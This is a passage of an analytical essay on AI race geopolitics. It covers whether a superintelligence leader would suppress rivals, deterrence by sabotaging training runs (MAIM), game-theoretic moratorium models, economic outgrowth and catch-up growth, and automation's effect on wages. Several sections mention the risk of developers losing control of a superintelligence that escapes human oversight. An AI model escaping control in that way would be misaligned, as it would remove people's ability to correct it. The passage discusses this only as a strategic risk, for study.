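The weakest of Bostrom's four premises is therefore that takeoff will be short compared with the leading developer's head start. A developer three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every four months. For the same head start to make it 256 times as capable, capability would have to double roughly every 11 days. The premises about power and blocking rivals depend on this one, since they are hard to believe when the leader is only slightly ahead.

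The premise could still become true, perhaps quickly, if one developer had its AI do nearly all of its research and stopped sharing that AI. Outsiders might have trouble noticing, because the developer's best systems would no longer appear in public rankings.

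## Would a first mover use its lead to stop rivals, and could rivals prevent it?

A country that could stop its rivals from building superintelligence might decide not to. The closest precedent is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would have controlled uranium and the plants that process it, inspected every country, and punished violators, and no country could have vetoed the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the talks failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should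 threaten the Soviet Union with war if it kept refusing international control.

The US government did not take that advice. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. A preventive war would also have killed huge numbers of people in a country that had recently been an ally. And the US seemed to have time, because American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

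This is one case and may not be typical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

The comparison with superintelligence is also loose. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might help its owner find secret laboratories and build more bombs. It might also disable a rival's computers without killing anyone, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, whereas China and Russia have them now. And if the lead in AI is a few months instead of the four years the United States had, the leader may not have time to decide whether to act.

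### A deal or an early attack

Aschenbrenner expects the leader to bargain. In *Situational Awareness*, the United States offers to share the benefits only once it is clear that it will win decisively. It makes the offer to avoid a last attempt at sabotage, and China accepts because it can no longer win. He models this deal on the agreement under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology.

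A deal would be hard to time because China has little reason to accept one until the United States is clearly ahead, and by then China would have no way to punish the United States for breaking its promises. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States gained that lead.

He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side very little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme would be just as tempting.

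His plan therefore depends on the size of the lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safer and still be in front, but if it were only two months ahead, he expects it would race without any margin for safety.

A leader that expects to be overtaken has a reason to act early. Suppose it has an 80% chance of disabling its rival's data centres today, but only a 40% chance next year, after the rival has caught up and dispersed its computers. If it is convinced that the rival would use superintelligence against it, waiting halves its chance of preventing that. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that there would be a limited period before one side gained a permanent lead, and that each side's incentive to disable enemy computing clusters in that period would be big. The follower has the same incentive as the leader, so both might want to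 strike in the same few months.

Advocates of preventive war made a similar argument in the 1940s. American leaders rejected it partly because they thought they could live with a Soviet bomb, and so far they have been right. A government that thinks it could live with a rival's superintelligence has much less reason to strike.

### Would nuclear weapons protect the followers?

Aschenbrenner thinks a large lead would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show that a lead would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

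The political scientist James Fearon disagrees with Aschenbrenner. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could not test the whole plan in advance.

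The attack would also have to be almost perfect. A country with 500 warheads could still retaliate with five after a surprise attack destroyed 99% of them. This makes Fearon's argument convincing for AGI and early superintelligence, but less convincing for a system far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison of humans facing such a system to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

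Even if Fearon is right, leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to become useless might attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals could stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers,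 and bomb the data centre if that failed.

During the Cold War, nuclear states deterred attacks by threatening to retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would instead threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, so deterrence works only if they notice the project in time.

Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing. The same building could be used to answer customers' questions one week and to automate AI research the next. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

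Rivals would also have trouble deciding what should trigger sabotage. Suppose China announced that it would sabotage any American project in which AI did most of the research. AI's share of the research might rise from 50% to 55% to 60% over several months, and no single step would look worth a war. A lower threshold would threaten ordinary commercial work, while with a higher one China might find out too late.

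*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, goes further and argues that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This seems right for a threat to destroy a country's entire AI industry. A threat to delay one training run by a few weeks is more believable, but such a short delay would not deter anyone with a long lead.

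According to Mueller, the leader can also prepare by hardening and hiding its facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals transparency or shared technology so that they prefer not to attack. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it, or even that it happened, since training runs also fail by accident.

MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a description of what rivals would try than as a plan for keeping the peace. It might slow a leader, which could be enough if the race was already close.

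### The case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two premises of the case for racing and ask what else follows from them. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

If both are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project is finished. China would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety. Failing to protect the research from espionage would let rivals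 keep up, while protecting it would give them more reason to attack.

The conditions that would give a first mover a decisive advantage also raise the danger of losing control of the system. Gradual improvement would give rivals time to respond, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. If the developers lost control of a system able to defeat the world's armies, it could defeat their own country's army too. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded the system could use it to overthrow their own government.

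Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (10 instead of 2), and by racing if it expects the other to race (1 instead of 0).

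With those numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so inspections would not have to be very reliable. But that low threshold depends mostly on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

Some governments might also not see a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that would build superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own project, but a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome from a Chinese project if it abstains. The trust dilemma argument is strong against people who say both that superintelligence would decide everything and that racing to it is fairly safe. But a government that trusted its engineers and thought it could finish before anyone reacted could still prefer to win.

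Researchers also disagree about inspection. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman draw on this theory and think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But in the collection that includes Fearon's paper, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it meets neither. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to identify.

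Katzke and Futerman discuss one kind of project, while Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI in general, so they could both be right. But the largest data centres now belong to companies that use them to serve customers, so a separate superintelligence project is hard to identify.

### When would a moratorium pay?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad loss of control would have to be before self-interested countries stopped racing. In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses takes every precaution and avoids that risk.

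A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If either country loses control, both get −C. A country's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

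The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and on uncertainty σ. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

so equal rivals have a 50% chance each. A country that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds by e^B, where B = 0.15 ÷ σ. With σ = 0.1 that is about 4.5, which turns a 50% chance of winning into 82%.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these payoffs:

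| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. When C is 3, each country does best by copying the other, which they call Trust. When C is 10, each country does better by pausing, even if its rival races, which they call Safe Harmony.

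The boundaries come from two conditions. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a country should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and should pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s, the safety level of a country that races, is 0.85. For the equal rivals in the table, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because racing then improves a country's odds by less. With σ = 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

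The case most relevant to suppression is one where one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice between racing and pausing. For values of C between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses because its lead allows it to, and the follower races because that is its only chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Their countries cannot attack each other, but a real leader in this position would have an obvious motive to stop the follower by force.

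The threshold of 1.6 depends heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues infer from surveys of researchers. It seems easy to meet if losing control could mean extinction, but if a country could race just as fast with a 5% risk, the threshold for equal rivals would rise to about 6.8, and with a 1% risk to about 38. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk low would therefore race even when the potential harm would make a more worried government stop. The model also assumes that someone eventually wins even if both pause, so its "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a lasting ban.

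Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. That evidence is mixed, since President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

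### Two more assessments of a race

Root extends his model of mutual sabotage with "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, the chance to play repeatedly, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the contest less stable, even repeated play, which often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheats later. The threat of later punishment doesn't deter a country that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest.

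Root agrees with Roussel and colleagues that a big enough shared danger can make cooperation rational. This is unsurprising, because both models add a loss that falls on everybody, and almost any game becomes cooperative if that loss is large enough. The models are more useful for showing what works against cooperation, such as a winner-take-all prize or a chance to strike first.

Rendall and colleagues, who use no formal model, consider three risks: a country losing the race, the race causing a war, and AI escaping human control. They think that the third is the worst and that analysts of international relations have mostly ignored it. Leonard Dung is an author of both this paper and the moratorium paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

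Rendall and colleagues are undecided about whether rivals would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

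They also doubt that both countries are racing to superintelligence. China does not obviously behave as if it were, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be very unlikely to do. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. They suggest that the United States share what it learns about controlling AI, as it shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

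### What makes suppression, stalemate or war more likely

A leader is most likely to suppress its rivals when it is far ahead, is confident that it controls its system, and can stop them without killing many people. Some rivals would be much easier to stop than others. A government can stop a company on its own territory by law, and might stop a small country with threats, but neither method would work on China or the United States. So the first country or company to build superintelligence could stop most of its rivals and still face competition from one or two nuclear powers.

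A stalemate is more likely if leads stay at a few months, because each side could then damage the other's projects and neither could be sure of disarming the other. Both sides might hold back, or both might build superintelligence and deter each other. Between the United States and China, a stalemate currently seems more plausible than one side suppressing the other.

War becomes more likely when governments believe the balance of power is about to shift permanently and cannot tell who is ahead. Sarah Kreps, in the collection with Fearon and Mueller, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, arguing that speed is the problem because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument works only if the race is transparent as well as fast, and countries that fear sabotage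 have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

Making second place less frightening would also help. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make itself resilient enough to survive whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the moratorium model, this amounts to lowering W. If losing were half as bad (W = 0.5), two equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause once C reached about 0.3, instead of 1.6.

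## Could a country pull ahead for good through economic growth alone?

A country could also come to dominate without sabotaging or attacking anyone. If its economy grew faster than the rest of the world's for long enough, other countries would eventually produce too little to compete. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

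### Growth that keeps speeding up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative size, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times British output in a century.

Under superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI and robots can do physical as well as mental work. A country today can spend its output on machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do the work and produce still more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

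A simple equation shows why this would favour the leader:

dY/dt = Y²

Here Y is a country's output and t is time. The growth rate equals Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. A country that starts at Y₀ has an output of Y₀ ÷ (1 − Y₀t) at time t. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
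|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 99% |

In this toy model, the leader's output becomes infinite at time 1, which cannot happen. Real growth would run into limits on energy, minerals and how fast factories can build things. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that an economy 30 times larger could not just be a bigger version of today's, because the world doesn't have enough of the resources we use now.

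In the toy model, the follower is always exactly one unit of time behind the leader, reaching an output of 1 at time 1, so it catches up if output has a limit. Suppose output can never exceed 10. The leader reaches that limit at time 0.9, when its output is eleven times the follower's. The follower reaches it at time 1.9, and the two are then equal. So a lead that comes only from faster growth is temporary unless the leader uses it to get something permanent.

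### Why the leader would need half the world economy

In the toy model, each country grows on its own. In reality, countries that trade can draw on each other's output, so their growth depends on the size of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got AGI at once and the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would be about three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull ahead for good.

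He finds it plausible that the United States could reach that level by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would be about 73%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

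Other economists expect much less change. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) simulate the world economy to 2100. Even with transformative AI, the United States ends the century with 25.3% of world output and China with 16.9%. They call this long-run American hegemony, but it is far short of outgrowing the rest of the world. They model AI as a much faster rise in capital's share of the economy, not as growth that keeps accelerating, so their result doesn't refute Davidson's, though it does show how much his argument depends on that acceleration.

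A bloc with more than half of world output would still have to limit its trade with everyone else, and no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce more of them. Suppose a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a government might accept that loss, or avoid most of it by reducing trade gradually. It could also use the threat of a break to get better terms.

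Members of such a bloc would have reason to distrust each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less of this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### Would other countries copy the technology?

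Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy technologies the leader has to invent. Copying is part of how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Copying AI can be easy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign engineers can also copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

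Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI that can only think is worth more when combined with them. Workers in a German factory might use an American system to learn how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell to the German company, it might keep most of the gain.

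To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer in the short run. Davidson doubts the government is coordinated enough to do so, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks the US and its allies are more likely to extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do it.

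Kokotajlo disagreed with him in an online exchange, arguing that copying, like the leaks and spying discussed earlier, happens at human speed however fast the leader moves. Suppose engineers need a year to work out how a foreign product was made. A leader progressing 100 times faster than normal would make a century of ordinary progress in that time, so the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. If AI also made copying 100 times faster, the engineers would need less than four days and would be only one year of ordinary progress behind.

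Davidson replied that copying should speed up about as much as inventing does, since it is easier to start from a finished product than from nothing. The two were picturing different situations. Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would have superintelligence, and he accepted that technology would spread almost 100 times faster if countries like Germany and Brazil also had superintelligence. Davidson accepted that, in a very fast intelligence explosion, a follower six months behind might copy too slowly to keep up.

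They still disagreed about factories. Davidson expects progress in software to slow eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories take years to build, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could own more than half the world's useful machinery before others caught up, so even a small country might outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

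They also disagreed about how well companies like ASML could bargain. One argument was that ASML could demand a large share of the profits and, if the leader refused, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could buy the company, hack it or lure away its suppliers.

Davidson's view fits the present better because the leading developers sell their models to foreign customers and rivals are only months behind. Kokotajlo's view would become more plausible if one developer kept its best system to itself.

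### Space and single companies

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could have far more energy than everyone else combined.

Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources, since rivals would notice and claim some themselves. But even a proportional division could make a lead last. In the toy model with a limit of 10, the leader has 92% of all output when it stops growing. If the two countries divided the solar system at that moment in proportion to their output, the follower would still catch up on Earth, but the leader would keep 92% of the resources beyond it.

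He concludes that the leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of it, and if that doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks this is unlikely. He expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest didn't grow. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.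 A government would also have strong reason to intervene before a company became that powerful.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma's simulations for RAND address the same question with a more complex model, and they produced hundredfold income gaps in about half of all runs. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. His model tracks how good each economy's AI is, how widely the economy uses it, and how much hardware it has to run it on. Differences in these factors create income gaps, and capital amplifies the gaps, either quickly or with a delay.

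Whether the lead lasts depends on which feedbacks are strong. As explained earlier, a lead can grow because better AI helps to build better AI, or because wider use and better technology encourage each other. In the model it can also grow through hardware. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use AI more widely, and the experience improves the technology and raises its income again. When capital adjusts quickly and a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each side can use, the lead grows if

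β × μ > λx × (λh − μ)

As before, β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and λx is the rate at which a lead in technology would fade by itself. λh is the same rate for hardware, and μ is how strongly extra income speeds up the building of hardware. Sytsma ties μ to the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure. If both leads fade at 0.2 a year, the condition works out as follows:

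| Share of income spent on AI hardware (μ) | Roughly comparable to | β must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | worldwide cloud spending in late 2025 | 13 |
| 2.4% | the four big US companies' 2026 plans, as a share of US output | 1.5 |
| 10% | a wartime mobilisation | 0.2 |

Sytsma considers only values of β between 0 and 1, so in this example a country can make its lead permanent through hardware spending only if it spends much more on AI than any country does now. If leads faded more slowly, less spending would be enough.

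His results fit this. Only 82 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps arose without self-improving AI, 80 of them mainly through hardware and two mainly through wider use. Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. A lead can also reinforce itself without becoming very large. In the runs where the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

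Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. The more forceful response restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of those with it. Trying to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI prevented such a gap in 19% and under 1% of runs, respectively. Starting the response earlier helped more than making it stronger. But it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's supplies unless it controlled something irreplaceable, such as the machines that make chips.

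The model has no explicit trade and no third countries. It represents copying only through the rates at which leads fade, and Sytsma drew those rates from wide ranges, so the model cannot show whether Davidson or Kokotajlo is right about how fast technology would spread.

Sytsma applies the model to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 seemed to match the best American AI models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. Many people took this as a sign that leads in AI don't last, and Davidson cites it as an example of a follower copying and improving on American methods. Sytsma thinks it showed only that a follower can catch up in what its AI models can do. The gaps in how widely countries use AI, and in how much hardware they have, could keep growing. This doesn't necessarily favour the United States, because China is good at building infrastructure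 and using technology on a large scale. A country could therefore gain a lasting economic lead without having the best AI models, which fits Ding's history of earlier technologies.

### Countries that adopt AI late

Most countries are in no position to lead in AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by a grant-maker who works on growth in poor countries, estimates how much the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would lose if their countries adopted AI late.

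The essay gives several reasons to expect a delay, even though people in poor countries can already use chatbots. AI is better at mental work than at physical work, and rich countries do more mental work. Poor countries pay higher interest rates, which makes robots more expensive to finance. Robots also need reliable electricity and people who can repair them. Low wages make automation less worthwhile too. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi who costs $2,000.

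*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note for the essay, estimates how many years later poor countries would automate than rich ones. If robots cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and the cost of automation halves every three years, automation becomes worthwhile in the poor country about ten years later (3 × log₂ 10). Latham-Proença also uses ten years as his central estimate of the delay. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after, but they have taken longer to use such technologies as intensively as rich countries do.

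In the central scenario, machines take over all work in the leading economies within 15 years, which raises their growth from 2% to 18% a year. Developing countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points, but ten years later. Once both have the full boost, the cost of the delay is

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(boost × delay) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI immediately. The lost income is worth about $1.2 quadrillion today, or roughly 11 times the world's annual output. As in the toy model with two economies, the delay stays the same length but leads to a larger loss of income as growth speeds up.

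This estimate depends heavily on how much AI raises growth. The 18% comes from another theoretical model of full automation. If machines took over only half of the work people do now, growth would reach 7.7%, and developing countries would be about 1.8 times as rich if they adopted AI immediately as they would be if they adopted it late. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. With a boost that small, a ten-year delay would cost developing countries about 5% of their income.

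Assuming a fixed delay could also be too optimistic, because some countries may never automate as much as the leaders. Mali, for example, has still not caught up with the industrial revolution. Its output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

### Falling behind or becoming poorer

None of this means that people in late-adopting countries would become poorer. Latham-Proença assumes that developing countries would grow by 2.5% a year without AI, from an average income of $4,200. His equations then give these incomes after 25 years:

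| Path | Average income |
|---|---|
| No boost from AI | about $7,800 |
| Boost arrives ten years late | about $22,000 |
| Boost arrives immediately | about $108,000 |

With the delay, people in developing countries are on average more than five times as rich as they were and nearly three times as rich as they would have been without AI, though many individuals could still be worse off. They also fall far behind the leading economies, where incomes grow about 23-fold over the same period.

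Nothing in Latham-Proença's model would close the gap, but the Coefficient Giving essay considers several ways it might close later. If the boost to growth were temporary everywhere, developing countries would catch up after a delay. If it lasted, they would have to grow faster than the leaders for a time to catch up. Catching up is easier when growth comes from ideas, which anyone can copy, than when it comes from expensive machines.

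Late adopters could become poorer in absolute terms if AI took away income they already have. South Korea's income per person rose almost 500-fold in the 70 years to 2020, and *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* attributes much of this to exports kept cheap by low wages. If robots in rich countries could make clothes more cheaply than workers in Bangladesh, countries hoping to follow South Korea would lose that route to growth, and Bangladesh would also lose jobs and export earnings it already has.

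Investors could also move their money to the leading economies, where returns would be higher. Macro Hive, a financial research service, summarises an IMF paper's forecast that AI will pull capital out of developing countries and lower their output for a time. Even a temporary fall could do lasting damage to governments with large debts or to families that take their children out of school.

Trade would help some countries more than others. A country that exports copper or lithium might do very well if the leading countries were building huge numbers of robots, while one that mainly exports cheap labour might have little to sell them. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends more on their capacity to use it than on their access to it.

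Early data point the same way, though weakly. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI brings the largest gains to industries that rely on knowledge and skilled workers, and warns that it may widen income gaps between countries. But the paper measures growth only between 2022 and 2023, when few companies were making much use of the new AI models, and it can't measure the effect of systems that could themselves supply the skills a country lacks. A country short of engineers would gain a great deal from a superintelligence that could do their work, if the country could afford the electricity and the owner was willing to sell access.

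## If superintelligence stays under control, do owners, workers or users gain most?

Suppose people keep control of superintelligence, markets still set prices, and courts still enforce property rights. Who gains within a country then depends largely on what people have to sell. Workers compete with the machines for wages, shareholders collect the machines' profits, and both buy what the machines produce. Most economic models of who gains are about AGI, but they also apply to superintelligence as long as it runs on computers and machines that cost money.

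### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model all work as small tasks that differ only in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. A unit of capital does these tasks as well as a unit of labour, but only people can do the rest. Doing more of one task is worth little without more of the others, just as a restaurant gains little from cooking faster if it can't also serve faster.

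Automation affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of work that only people can do. It also pushes people into a shrinking set of tasks. Workers earn more than machines only while

capital ÷ labour > automated share of tasks ÷ (1 − automated share of tasks)

If machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per unit of labour for machines to do all of those tasks. At 90% it needs more than 9, and at 99% more than 99. With less capital, some people do those tasks too and earn only what a machine would.

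In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is fixed at ten times the amount of labour. Wages rise to nearly seven times their original level as machines take over the first 80% or so of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91% of them.

Workers therefore benefit if capital accumulates quickly. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, their formulas give these results:

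| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | 29% |
| 15% | 6% a year | falls towards zero |
| 20% | none, after wages fall to what a machine earns | falls towards zero |

The third row shows how wages can rise while labour's share vanishes. Wages grow by 6% a year, but output grows by 18%, so workers get richer and receive an ever smaller part of the total. (The March 2024 version of the paper has the labour share going to one in this case, which must be a slip.)

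If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, and in the five-year version wages collapse after about three years. Based on their numbers, wages in both cases end up about 64% lower than at the start and stay there while output grows by 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

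These simulations leave out any general improvement in technology. If AI also sped up research, wages could rise even after full automation. Scarce minerals would have the opposite effect: when Korinek and Suh assume that minerals earn a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation. Workers would do better if society kept some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

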